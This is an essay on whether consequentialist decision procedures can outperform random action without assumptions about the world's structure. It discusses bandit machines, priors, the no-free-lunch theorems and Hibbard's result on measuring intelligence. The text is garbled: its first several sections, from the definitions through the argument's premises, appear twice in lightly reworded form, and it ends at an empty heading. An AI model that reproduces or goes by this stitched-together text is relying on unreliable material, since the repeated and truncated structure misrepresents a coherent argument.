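# Whether consequentialist decision procedures need assumptions about the structure of the world to do better than random action

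## The question and the terms needed to state it

A consequentialist decision procedure is a rule that picks acts by evaluating their expected or observed outcomes. People follow such rules constantly, as when they return to a restaurant because the last meal there was good. Epistemologists and decision theorists ask whether such a rule can do better than random choice without any assumption about how one part of the world bears on another. This question is closely related to the problem of induction. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have also studied a mathematical version of it through the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which all rules of a given kind perform equally well when averaged over a stated set of worlds.

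The simplest case is a gambling machine with several unmarked levers. Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook *Bandit Algorithms* describes a player who has pulled each of two levers five times. The left lever paid $10 twice and nothing three times, an average of $4 a pull. The right lever paid $10 once, an average of $2. The player has ten pulls left. Most people would favor the left lever, and Lattimore and Szepesvári ask how long the player should keep testing the right one before giving up on it.

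The ten past payoffs might not help the player choose. Suppose the maker of the machine settled the payoff of every lever on every round by a separate toss of the same coin. Then the left lever's record is no guide to its next payoff, and a player who studies the record will win, on average, exactly as much as one who ignores it and pulls at random. Random action here means ignoring all evidence and choosing among the available acts with equal probability.

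### A way of deciding, as opposed to a standard of rightness

In moral philosophy, "consequentialism" usually refers to the standard that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better consequences. This standard need not be a method for making decisions. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, starts from the familiar objection that people who try to apply the standard may predictably bring about worse outcomes than if they followed some other moral theory. Many consequentialists reply that the objection confuses the standard with a view about how to decide. They hold that people should decide in whatever way leads to the best outcomes, which could mean not calculating at all.

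Bergström (1996), in *Reflections on Consequentialism*, gives an example that shows the difference between consequentialism as a standard of right action and as a way of deciding. A man with enough money for a cinema ticket could instead buy a lottery ticket and give the winnings to Oxfam. Ten thousand tickets remain unsold, buyers may ask for any number they like, and number 4711 will win a million dollars. By the standard, he ought to ask for number 4711, but he has no way of knowing this. Bergström concludes that the standard is false, because he thinks a moral norm must be able to guide action. Many defenders of the standard would accept the result, since the standard concerns which act is best and could be true even if nobody could ever find the best act except by luck. This report can leave the dispute open because it concerns only consequentialism as a way of deciding.

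The reply that Ord examines does not solve the problem, though. Someone who adopts a decision procedure for its good results is choosing among procedures by their consequences, and needs a reason to think that a procedure that has worked well will continue to do so. Yudkowsky (2008) made a similar point about moral inquiry in *Could Anything Be Right?*, arguing that a person who knew nothing about morality would have no procedure more likely than others to discover it, and no higher-level procedure more likely than others to discover such a procedure.

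### Worlds, policies, priors and expected payoff

A world, or environment, is a full specification of which outcome follows each act, or each sequence of acts. For the machine, it can be written as a table with a row for every round, a column for every lever and a payoff in every cell, including the cells for pulls the player never makes. With two levers, two rounds and payoffs of 0 or 1, the table has four cells, so there are sixteen possible worlds. A near equivalent in decision theory is David Lewis's "dependency hypothesis", which *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* adopts. A dependency hypothesis is a maximally specific statement of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now.

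A policy is a rule that gives an act for every possible history of acts and observations. For example, "Pull left first, then pull left again if it pays and right if it doesn't" is a policy for two rounds. Random action is also a policy if we allow policies to give probabilities over acts instead of a single act.

A prior is the set of weights that possible worlds have before any evidence is in. The uniform prior gives every world the same weight, one sixteenth each in the small case. The expected payoff of a policy π is then its average total payoff over worlds, by weight:

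V(π) = Σ P(w) · U(π, w)

Here P(w) is the weight of world w, U(π, w) is the total that π collects in w, and the sum runs over all worlds.

Under the uniform prior, the policy of staying after a win and switching after a loss has an expected payoff of 1 over the two rounds, the same as random action. A different prior puts half the weight on the world in which the left lever always pays and the right never does, and half on its mirror image. Under this prior, the policy collects 2 in one world and 1 in the other, an average of 1.5, while random action still averages 1. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) calls such a difference in average performance between rules under a given prior a "free lunch".

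### What it means to outperform random action

The phrase "better than random action" has at least four meanings. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example that distinguishes them. On each of three mornings, a person guesses before breakfast whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based only on the earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one.

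From here on, unless qualified, "outperform" means to earn **a higher payoff averaged over worlds**. If the eight histories have equal weight, every rule is wrong half the time on average, and so is a coin. The ranking of the rules can change with the weights, so a claim that one rule outperforms another is incomplete without the prior that sets them.

No oatmeal rule or lever policy does better than random action in every world. For any deterministic policy, there is a table in which every cell it opens is empty and every other cell gives a reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a more general result. In the class of all environments that a computer program could generate, every policy is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The proof finds a history at which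 the policy and its supposed superior choose different actions, then builds an environment that gives full reward forever after the policy's action and none forever after any other. The supposed superior does worse in that environment. Failing to win everywhere is therefore no special discredit to consequentialist procedures, because sensible and foolish rules all fail in this way.

**A better result in the actual world.** Whatever the oatmeal turns out to be like, 16 of the 128 rules will have predicted it perfectly, but a different 16 would have done so if history had gone differently. Bergström's lottery has the same form. "Ask for number 4711" earns a million dollars in the actual world, where a random purchase from the unsold tickets earns $100 on average. Some rule will nearly always beat random action in this sense, but it is hard to have a reason beforehand to think that a particular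 rule will.

A rule is **right more often than not** if it picks the best act in more than half of cases, regardless of how much is at stake in each. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö believes that trying to maximize expected utility probably gives better results in the long run than any other strategy. Bergström replies that even if it does, it need not pick the right act more often than not. Suppose one lever pays $1 on every pull, and another pays $100 on one pull in ten, unpredictably, and otherwise nothing. A player who always pulls the second lever earns $10 a pull on average but has the wrong lever nine times out of ten. A rule can also do better than chance without being right more often than not. With ten levers, a rule that finds the best one three times in ten does so three times as often as chance but is still usually wrong.

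### Structure

Structure is any dependence, under the prior, that makes the outcome of one act evidence about the outcome of another. A prior has no structure if, for every act b and every set of other acts,

P(outcome of b | outcomes of the other acts) = P(outcome of b).

Checking acts two at a time can miss a dependence among their payoffs. Suppose each of three levers has a payoff of 0 or 1, and the prior gives equal probability to the four worlds in which the payoffs sum to an even number. Learning one payoff leaves each of the others equally likely to be 0 or 1, but learning any two determines the third.

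On this definition, structure is a property of the prior, not of any single world. The uniform prior includes orderly-looking tables, such as one whose left column is all ones, but gives each the same weight as any disordered table. Structure depends on whether the prior gives orderly tables more total weight than the uniform prior does.

Acts at different times count as different acts, so pulling the left lever on Monday and pulling it on Tuesday open two different cells of the table. If the two pulls counted as one act, we would already be assuming that a lever behaves tomorrow as it did today, and the question is whether assumptions of that sort are needed. Lattimore and Szepesvári make the assumption explicitly. In their basic setting, the stationary stochastic bandit, each lever's payoffs come from a distribution that belongs to that lever and does not depend on earlier choices or payoffs.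 A player who has averaged $4 from one lever and $2 from the other therefore has some evidence about which will pay more in future. They add that the framework could model almost anything, given a rich enough class of environments, but "with too much generality it becomes impossible to say much".

Structure helps an agent only when it links an act whose outcome the agent has seen to an act the agent can still take. For example, on any one morning, exactly one of the guesses "tasty" and "not tasty" is correct, so the outcome of either guess reveals the outcome of the other. This link does not help the agent, because it sees the outcome only after it has made that morning's guess.

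### The argument

1. To choose by consequences, an agent needs predictions about what each available act would bring about.
2. Every available act is untried, since even a repetition is a new act, so predictions about it need a link to what the agent has already observed.
3. Without an assumed link, all predictions about untried acts are equally good.
4. Therefore, without an assumed link, choosing by consequences is no better than chance.

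The first premise is close to a definition. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes consequentialist reasoning as selecting policies based on their predicted consequences. The habit of repeating whatever brought food last time involves no explicit forecast, but it depends on a link as much as any forecast does, because it does better than chance only where food tends to turn up in the same place.

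The second premise also applies when a player can look inside the machine, because looking is an act too. If the machine has a glass front and the player sees coins behind one lever, that observation bears on the next payoff only if the prior connects the two. If Hume was right about induction, the agent cannot get this connection from experience alone.

Most of the disagreement is over the third premise, which is true under the uniform prior. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) show in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that, under this prior, past data do not change the probability of any answer about an unseen case. After a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one. They take this as a reason to look for a better prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the uniform prior itself, which they say one can see as an explicit assumption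 that learning is impossible.

That objection seems to me to expose a real gap.

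## The question and the terms needed to state it

A consequentialist decision procedure is a rule that picks acts by evaluating their expected or observed outcomes. People often follow such rules, for example when they return to a restaurant because their last meal there was good. Epistemologists and decision theorists ask whether such a rule can do better than random choice without any assumption about how one part of the world bears on another. This question is closely related to the problem of induction. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have also studied a mathematical version of it through the no-free-lunch theorems, which are proofs that all rules of a given kind perform equally well on average over a stated set of worlds.

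The simplest case is a gambling machine with several unmarked levers. In *Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook on such choices, Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a player who has pulled each of two levers five times and has ten pulls left. The left lever paid $10 twice, an average of $4 a pull, and the right lever paid $10 once, an average of $2. Most people would favor the left lever, and Lattimore and Szepesvári ask how long the player should keep testing the right one before giving up on it.

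The ten past payoffs may be no help in choosing a lever. Suppose the maker of the machine settled each lever's payoff on each round by a separate toss of the same coin. The left lever's record would then be no guide to its next payoff, and a player who studied the record would win, on average, exactly as much as a player who ignored it and pulled at random. Random action here means choosing among the available acts with equal probability, ignoring all evidence.

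### A way of deciding, as opposed to a standard of rightness

In moral philosophy, "consequentialism" usually names the standard that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better consequences. A standard need not be a method for deciding what to do. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, starts from the familiar objection that a person who tries to apply the standard may predictably bring about worse outcomes than she would by following another moral theory. Many consequentialists reply that the objection confuses the standard with a view about how to decide. They hold that people should decide in whatever way leads to the best outcomes, which could mean not calculating consequences at all.

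Bergström's *Reflections on Consequentialism* (1996) gives an example that shows the difference between consequentialism as a standard and as a way of deciding. A man with enough money for a cinema ticket could instead buy a lottery ticket and give the winnings to Oxfam. Ten thousand tickets remain unsold, buyers may ask for any number they like, and number 4711 will win a million dollars. According to the standard, he ought to ask for number 4711, but he has no way of knowing this. Bergström concludes that the standard is false, because he thinks a moral norm must be able to guide action. Many defenders of the standard would accept the result. The standard concerns which act is best, and it could be true even if nobody could find the best act except by luck. This report does not need to settle the dispute, because it is only about consequentialism as a way of deciding.

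But the reply that Ord examines does not remove the problem. Someone who adopts a decision procedure for its good results is choosing among procedures by their consequences, and needs a reason to think that a procedure that has worked well will continue to. Yudkowsky (2008) argued similarly in *Could Anything Be Right?* that a person who knew nothing about morality would have no procedure that seemed more likely than others to discover it, and no higher-level procedure that seemed more likely than others to produce such a procedure.

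### Worlds, policies, priors and expected payoff

A world, or environment, fully specifies which outcome follows each act or sequence of acts. For the machine, we can represent a world as a table with a row for every round, a column for every lever and a payoff in every cell, including the cells for levers the player doesn't pull. With two levers, two rounds and payoffs of 0 or 1, the table has four cells, so there are sixteen possible worlds. A near equivalent in decision theory is David Lewis's "dependency hypothesis", which *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* adopts. A dependency hypothesis is a maximally specific statement of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now.

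A policy is a rule that gives an act for every possible history of acts and observations. "Pull left; if it pays, pull left again; if not, pull right" is a policy for two rounds. Random action is also a policy if a policy may give probabilities instead of a single act.

A prior is the set of weights that possible worlds have before any evidence is in. The uniform prior gives every world the same weight, one sixteenth each in the small case. The expected payoff of a policy π is then its average total payoff over worlds, by weight:

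V(π) = Σ P(w) · U(π, w)

Here P(w) is the weight of world w, U(π, w) is the total that π collects in w, and the sum runs over all worlds.

Under the uniform prior, the policy of staying after a win and switching after a loss has an expected payoff of 1 over the two rounds, the same as random action. A different prior puts half its weight on the world in which the left lever always pays and the right never does, and half on its mirror image. Under this prior, the policy collects 2 in one world and 1 in the other, an average of 1.5, while random action still averages 1. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) uses the term "free lunch" for this kind of difference between the average performance of two rules under a given prior.

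### What it means to outperform random action

The phrase "do better than random action" has at least four meanings, and a small example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) helps to distinguish them. On each of three mornings, a person guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last.

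A rule outperforms random action, in the usual sense, if its payoff averaged over worlds is higher. Below, "outperform" has this meaning unless otherwise stated. If the eight histories have equal weight, every oatmeal rule is wrong half the time on average, and so is a coin flip. Different weights can rank the rules differently, so a claim that a rule outperforms random action is incomplete without a prior, which sets the weights.

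Requiring a procedure to do better than random action in every world would be far more demanding, and no deterministic policy could meet that standard. For any such policy, there is a world in which every option it picks pays nothing and all the others pay. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove more generally that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all environments that a computer program could generate. This means that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Their proof finds a history after which the policy and a supposedly better rival choose different actions. It then builds an environment that pays full reward forever after the policy's action and nothing forever after any other, so the rival does worse there. Failing to do better in every world is therefore not a special weakness of consequentialist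 procedures.

Or one might care only about the actual world. Whatever the oatmeal turns out to be like, 16 of the 128 rules will have guessed it perfectly, but which 16 depends on the actual history. Similarly, in Bergström's lottery, the rule "Ask for number 4711" earns a million dollars in the actual world, while buying an unsold ticket at random earns $100 on average. Some rule will nearly always beat random action in this sense, but it is hard to have a reason beforehand to think that a particular rule will.

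A procedure might also be right more often than not, which depends only on how often it picks the best act, not on how much is at stake. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö believes that trying to maximize expected utility probably gives better results in the long run than any other strategy. Bergström replies that even if it does, it need not pick the right act more often than not. Suppose one lever pays $1 every time, and another pays $100 on one pull in ten, unpredictably, and otherwise nothing. A player who always pulls the second lever earns $10 a pull on average but has the wrong lever nine times out of ten. Being right more often than not is also different from being right more often than chance. With ten levers, a rule that finds the best one three times in ten is right three times as often as random choice, but is still usually wrong.

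### Structure

Structure is any dependence, under the prior, that makes the outcome of one act evidence about the outcome of another. A prior has no structure if, for every act b and every set of other acts,

P(outcome of b | outcomes of the other acts) = P(outcome of b).

Checking acts two at a time can miss dependence among their payoffs. Suppose three levers each yield 0 or 1, and the prior gives equal probability to the four worlds in which the total is even. Learning one lever's payoff leaves each of the others equally likely to be 0 or 1, but learning any two determines the third.

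On this definition, structure is a property of the prior, not of any single world. A table whose left column is all ones looks orderly, but the uniform prior gives it the same weight as every disordered one. Dependence comes from how the prior distributes weight over the tables.

Acts at different times count as different acts, so pulling the left lever on Monday and pulling it on Tuesday open two different cells. If the two pulls counted as one act, we would already be assuming that a lever behaves tomorrow as it did today, which is the sort of assumption in question. Lattimore and Szepesvári make this assumption openly. In their simplest setting, the stationary stochastic bandit, each lever's payoffs come from a distribution that belongs to that lever and does not depend on earlier choices or payoffs. Because the distribution doesn't change, an average of $4 from one lever and $2 from another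 gives the player some evidence about which will pay more in future. They add that the framework could model almost anything, given a rich enough class of environments, but "with too much generality it becomes impossible to say much".

Some structure does not help an agent choose. On any one morning, exactly one of the guesses "tasty" and "not tasty" is correct, so the outcome of either guess reveals the outcome of the other, but only after the time for guessing is over. A link between two acts helps only when the agent has seen the outcome of one and can still take the other.

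### The argument

1. To choose by consequences, an agent needs predictions about what each available act would bring about.
2. Every available act is untried, since even a repetition is a new act, so predictions about it need a link to what the agent has already observed.
3. Without an assumed link, all predictions about untried acts are equally good.
4. Therefore, without an assumed link, choosing by consequences is no better than chance.

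The first premise is close to a definition. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes consequentialist reasoning as selecting policies by their predicted consequences. Some rules, such as repeating whatever brought food last time, involve no explicit forecast. But that rule does better than chance only where food tends to turn up in the same place, so it depends on a regularity in the world as much as any forecast does.

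The second premise also applies when the machine has a glass front and the player can see coins behind one lever. Looking is itself an act, and what the player sees bears on the next payoff only if the player's prior connects the two. If Hume was right about induction, experience alone cannot supply that connection.

Most of the disagreement is over the third premise, which is true under the uniform prior. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) show in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that, under this prior, past data do not change the probability of any answer about an unseen case. After a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one. They take this as a reason to look for a better prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the uniform prior is itself a strong assumption, in effect that learning is impossible.

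Their objection exposes a gap in the argument. Having no view about whether Monday's payoffs bear on Tuesday's is different from assuming that they don't, and a person needs a further principle to get from having no view to giving every world equal weight. A defender of the argument can answer that a person with no view still has no reason to expect the lever to pay again rather than stop paying. That is a fair answer, but it changes the meaning of the conclusion. If every world gets equal weight, choosing by consequences has the same expected payoff as random action. Without weights there is no expected payoff to compare, so "no better than chance" can only mean that nobody has a reason to think choosing by consequences is better.

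The levers must also be indistinguishable in advance. A player who thinks that the left lever pays nine times in ten and the right lever once in ten can beat random action by always pulling left, even if no outcome is evidence about any other. The third premise excludes this case because the player already predicts that one lever is better. *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, a forum post, derives a stricter result for two symmetric acts. Suppose that either act A will bring about some event and act B will not, or the reverse, and that the agent cannot put probabilities on these two possibilities. Suppose too that the agent's choice depends only on consequences, so that swapping what A and B bring about also swaps the chances of choosing them. The swap turns each possibility into the other, so the agent faces the same pair as before. The chance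 of choosing A must therefore equal the chance of choosing B, which makes random action the only consistent consequentialist procedure under these conditions.

One reply, from Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, is to put equal weight on computer programs instead of on tables of outcomes, which shifts weight towards simple, patterned worlds. Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), call it misguided to suppose that structured and random data are equally likely in any real situation. Their reply relies on the regularity of the actual world, so it is open to a charge of circularity. Researchers who study regret use no prior and look for guarantees that hold in every world. Regret is the best fixed act's total payoff minus the procedure's total payoff. A further problem is cluelessness, which means having no idea which of two acts has the better total consequences.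 According to *The Cluelessness Objection*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defends treating purely random distant effects as evenly balanced, so that foreseeable effects may still decide the choice.

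## Why every rule ties with random action when outcomes are unrelated

A game with three levers shows why observing outcomes doesn't help a player when the outcomes are unrelated. Each lever has a fixed payoff of 0 or 1, and the player pulls two different levers, one after the other. There are eight possible worlds, one for each combination of payoffs, and each has a probability of one eighth.

Ann, Bob and Carol all pull lever 1 first. If it pays, Ann pulls lever 2 next, and otherwise she pulls lever 3. Bob does the opposite. Carol ignores the result and tosses a coin to choose between levers 2 and 3. The table gives the payoff of each player's second pull in each world, with Carol's averaged over the two ways her coin can land.

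| Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 3 | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | | **1/2** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

Ann does better than Carol in two worlds, worse in two and equally well in four. Her first pull rules out half of the worlds, but whether or not it pays, levers 2 and 3 each pay in exactly half of the worlds that remain, so she learns nothing about the levers she can still choose. There are twelve deterministic rules for making two pulls (three choices for the first lever, then two choices after a payoff and two after a blank), and the same check works for all of them.

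The players tie on more than their average payoffs. Ann's two payoffs, in order, are "0, 0" in two of the eight worlds, "0, 1" in two, "1, 0" in two and "1, 1" in two. Bob also gets each of these sequences in two worlds, though not always the same two as Ann. So even a cautious player, who would rather have a certain payoff of 1 than an even chance of 0 or 2, has no reason to prefer Ann's rule to Bob's.

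### The theorem and its proof

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that the same thing happens with any finite number of acts and payoffs. Their subject was search, in which a program looks for a high or low value of an unknown function by evaluating it at one point after another. Their points correspond to acts, the values to outcomes, the function to a world and the search algorithm to a policy. Theorem 1 in their paper is that, for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

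Σ P(dₘʸ | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(dₘʸ | f, m, a₂)

Here f is a function from a finite set of points, X, to a finite set of values, Y. The algorithm has evaluated m different points, and dₘʸ lists their values in the order the algorithm found them. P(dₘʸ | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a produces this list after m evaluations of f. Both sums run over every possible function from X to Y.

*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (Alabert, Caballero and colleagues, 2014) points out that, for deterministic algorithms, the theorem is a statement about counting. In each world, a deterministic algorithm either produces the record or doesn't, so each probability is 1 or 0 and the sum is the number of worlds in which the record appears. For Ann and Bob, this number was two for every record. With n acts and k possible payoffs there are kⁿ worlds, and any record of m payoffs appears in kⁿ⁻ᵐ of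 them, whatever the policy.

Wolpert and Macready prove this by induction on m, and the proof is short for deterministic policies. In the base case, m = 1, a deterministic policy has no evidence yet, so it has only one possible first act. Fixing that act's payoff leaves the payoffs of the other n − 1 acts free, so each possible value of the first payoff occurs in kⁿ⁻¹ worlds. This number is the same whichever act the policy takes first.

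Now suppose the count is correct for records of length m, and consider all the worlds in which a policy produces one particular record of that length. The policy performed the same m acts in all of these worlds, because each act depended only on the payoffs before it, and those were the same. Those m acts therefore have the same payoffs in all of these worlds. For each possible way of assigning payoffs to the other n − m acts, there is exactly one such world.

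The next act must be one of those untried acts. Whichever one the policy picks, that act yields each of the k payoffs in exactly one kth of the worlds, so a record of length m + 1 appears in kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ worlds. This count doesn't depend on which untried act the policy picked, so every policy has the same count at every length, which proves the theorem.

Dividing the counts by the total number of worlds gives probabilities under the uniform prior. Any given record of m payoffs has probability 1/kᵐ, the same as a given sequence of m rolls of a fair k-sided die. The payoff of the next untried act is independent of everything the agent has seen, and its distribution is the same whichever untried act the agent picks.

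The result for deterministic policies extends to policies that use chance. Acting randomly is equivalent to picking a deterministic policy at random, and if all the policies that could be picked have the same prospects, random action has those prospects too. Wolpert and Macready show this by repeating their proof with a probability distribution over the next point instead of a single choice.

The theorem applies to any rule for choosing an act from a history. An agent might build a causal model of the machine, revise it after every pull and calculate the expected payoff of each remaining lever. Under the uniform prior, that agent earns the same on average as one who pulls the levers from left to right. Wolpert and Macready's measures of performance depend only on the values found and leave out computing time. If computing time reduces the payoff at all, the agent who calculates does worse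 here than one who acts at random.

### Hill-climbing, and rules that beat chance

Hill-climbing is a standard search method that evaluates the points next to its current point, moves to the highest of them and repeats. Hill-descending moves to the lowest neighbor instead. Wolpert and Macready show that, averaged over all functions, the best value found after the same number of evaluations is equally high for both methods. The count includes every neighbor evaluated, not only those the algorithm moves to.

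Hill-climbing works on real hills because the ground near a high place is usually high too. Under the uniform prior, the height of one point is no evidence about the height of the next, so a climber is as likely to meet a cliff as a gentle slope. Most of the functions in the average are jagged in this way. The average also includes a smooth hill, but it includes every function that matches the hill at all the points evaluated so far and differs from it elsewhere.

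Wolpert and Macready also conclude that any algorithm does worse than random search just as readily as it does better. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, states more carefully that an algorithm loses to random search on as many functions as it wins, if each win or loss is weighted by its size. Without the weighting, the numbers can differ. Suppose three levers each pay $0, $1 or $10, which makes 27 equally likely worlds, and compare pulling lever 1 with pulling a lever at random. Lever 1 pays more than the average of the three levers in 11 worlds, less in 13 and the same in 3. But its wins are larger on average than its losses, and each total $39.33.

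So a rule can usually lose to random action, or usually beat it, and still tie with it on average. Wolpert and Macready give an example of two algorithms with equal averages, one of which sometimes beats the other by a wide margin but never loses by as much.

If every policy has the same prospects, we can answer some questions that look hard by working out the prospects of the simplest policy and applying the answer to all the others. Wolpert and Macready use this method to find what fraction of functions will lead an algorithm to a given mix of values. For example, if payoffs are 0 or 1, any policy that tries ten different acts will get a payoff of 1 exactly seven times in 120 of every 1,024 worlds, which is the same as the chance of getting seven heads in ten tosses of a fair coin.

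An agent can still gain by trying more acts, but not by choosing which ones to try. If each act is equally likely to have any of 100 values, an agent who tries 100 different acts has about a 63% chance of finding at least one with the highest value, compared with 1% for an agent who tries only one.

### Unequal weights

The uniform prior is the simplest one under which every policy ties, but Wolpert and Macready observe that the result also holds for any prior that draws each act's payoff independently from the same distribution. Suppose that each of the three levers pays with probability one tenth. The world in which no lever pays then has weight 0.729, while the world in which all three pay has weight 0.001.

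Ann's second pull still has the same chance of paying as Bob's and Carol's. The probability that lever 1 pays and lever 2 then pays is 0.01, and the probability that lever 1 fails and lever 3 then pays is 0.09, which gives a total of 0.1. The proof of the theorem needs only one change. Each payoff's share at the next untried act changes from 1/k to the share given by the common distribution, which is the same for every act.

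The result can therefore hold even if a person doesn't think all worlds are equally likely. She may be confident that payoffs are rare, or that most acts end in disaster, and still have no reason to prefer one untried act to another. To have a reason, she must either expect more from some acts at the outset or have seen something that bears differently on different acts.

Alabert and colleagues give a second simple case in which all policies tie, and it is nearly the reverse of independence. Every act has the same payoff, but the agent doesn't know what it is. One trial reveals the payoff of every other act, which is as much structure as a prior could have, but the information is useless because no act is better than any other. Structure is therefore not enough to make one policy better than another, even when the agent learns of it in time. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on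 No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when the worlds in a set are equally likely, all policies tie if and only if shuffling payoffs among acts never turns a world in the set into one outside it.

### Pulling the same lever twice

The proof assumes that the next act is always untried. This is reasonable in search, since evaluating a fixed function again at the same point only returns a value the searcher already has. Some practical algorithms do revisit old points. In an earlier report, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, Wolpert and Macready handle these algorithms by skipping the duplicates and comparing algorithms after equal numbers of distinct evaluations. They add that the resources needed to run an algorithm usually depend on this number anyway.

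A gambler is in a different position because a lever that pays can pay again. Suppose there are two levers, each with a payoff fixed at 0 or 1 for the whole game, and all four combinations are equally likely. Dora pulls the left lever first, then stays after a win and switches after a loss.

On the first round, Dora's chance of a payoff is 1/2. Half the time, the left lever pays and she keeps collecting from it in every later round. Otherwise, she switches to the right lever, which pays half the time, and if it pays she stays there. Her average in each later round is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, while a player who pulls at random averages 1/2. Over ten rounds, Dora expects 7.25 in total, compared with 5 for the random player. A player who follows the opposite rule, leaving a lever that pays and staying with one that doesn't, averages 1/4 in later rounds.

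Dora's consequentialist procedure outperforms random action under a prior that gives the four worlds equal weight, but payoffs persist in all four. If payoffs can change from round to round, two levers and ten rounds allow 1,048,576 different tables of payoffs. Every row matches the first in only four of those tables, and the prior puts all of its weight on them.

If the machine instead draws new payoffs for each round, every pull is an untried act, and Dora averages only 1/2 in every round. Between the extremes, her gain depends on how likely the payoffs are to last. If both levers keep their payoffs for the second round with probability q, and the machine otherwise draws new ones, she averages 1/2 + q/4 in that round.

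Her rule can also do worse than random action. If every payoff reverses after each round, a left lever that pays first will fail when Dora stays with it. If it fails first, she switches to the right lever, which pays half the time, although the left lever is now certain to pay. She averages 1/4 on the second round, and a player who follows the opposite rule averages 3/4. Past payoffs are excellent evidence in this machine, but Dora stays with a lever after a win, when she should expect it to fail.

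A gambler can also gain without pulling the same lever again. Wolpert and Macready extend their result to functions that change after every evaluation, as long as the average covers all the ways they could change. They contrast this with a function whose points lie in a ring and whose values all move one place along after each evaluation. An algorithm that moves along with the values will find the same one every time. A gambler who knew that payoffs moved this way around a ring of levers could follow a winning payoff, and she wouldn't repeat a lever until she had gone all the way round. Like Dora, she would gain because a payoff she had seen would still be available, in a place she could identify, when she next acted.

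### Worlds that respond to the agent

In the cases so far, a player's actions don't change the remaining payoffs. Outside a casino, most actions do change what is available later. A farmer who eats the seed corn, for example, will have nothing to plant in spring. Foresight might seem useful in such worlds even under equal weights, because an agent can try to steer towards good situations and away from bad ones.

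Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that this hope fails under a condition much like the ban on repeated acts. He was examining a proposal by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter to define an agent's intelligence as its average reward over many environments. That average depends on how the environments are weighted, and some weightings let a single environment dominate it. Hibbard asked what would happen if the weights favored no environment.

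He models an environment as a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. The agent cannot see the state. It chooses an action, and the state and action together determine an observation, a reward from a finite set R and the next state. The agent's score in a machine is a weighted average of its expected rewards over a fixed number of steps. Its overall score is an average over machines, with equal weight for machines that have the same number of states.

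Without a further condition, some agents would do better than others. Dora's two lasting levers are a finite-state machine with one state, to which every pull returns. Hibbard therefore considers only machines that can never repeat a state and that run for at least as many steps as the score covers. His Proposition 2 is that every agent then has the same overall score, the plain average of the rewards in R. If the possible rewards are 0, 1/4 and 1, every agent scores 5/12.

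The proof works by pairing machines that differ in only one reward. Take a state s, an action a and two possible rewards, say 0 and 1. For every machine that gives a reward of 0 for taking a in s, there is an otherwise identical machine that gives 1. Changing a reward doesn't change the sequence of states, so if one machine never repeats a state, neither does the other.

An agent placed in either machine receives the same observations and rewards until it acts in s, so it behaves the same way in both. It therefore has the same probability in both machines of arriving in s at a given step and taking a. It could tell the machines apart only by taking a in s, and by then the machine has left s for good.

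Every machine has such a twin for each alternative reward, so all the rewards are equally likely whatever state the agent is in and whichever action it takes. Its expected reward at each step is therefore the plain average of R. After taking a in s, the agent may well behave differently in the two machines, because it has seen a reward of 0 in one and 1 in the other. But the later rewards belong to other states, and the same argument applies to each of them.

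The agent's choices determine which states it passes through, but choosing between them doesn't help, because under equal weights no state has a higher expected reward than another. An agent that could see upcoming observations would do no better, because a given observation accompanies high rewards in exactly as many machines as low ones.

Hibbard admits that the condition may seem artificial but argues that the physical universe satisfies it. He cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information, which would make it a finite-state machine. He also takes the second law of thermodynamics to imply that the universe never returns to an earlier state. Someone who doubts this physics can still accept that each repetition of an act is a new act.

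Hibbard reads equal weights as describing environments whose "past behavior" is no guide to their future behavior. He concludes that a useful measure of intelligence must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past, not that intelligence is worthless. He says people manage to learn in a world that never repeats itself by recognizing that a new situation resembles earlier ones. Under equal weights, this resemblance would not help them predict rewards, because a state that differs from an earlier one only in a trivial detail is as likely to yield any given reward as a state that has nothing in common with the earlier one.

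### The "maxentropy universe" and the actual one

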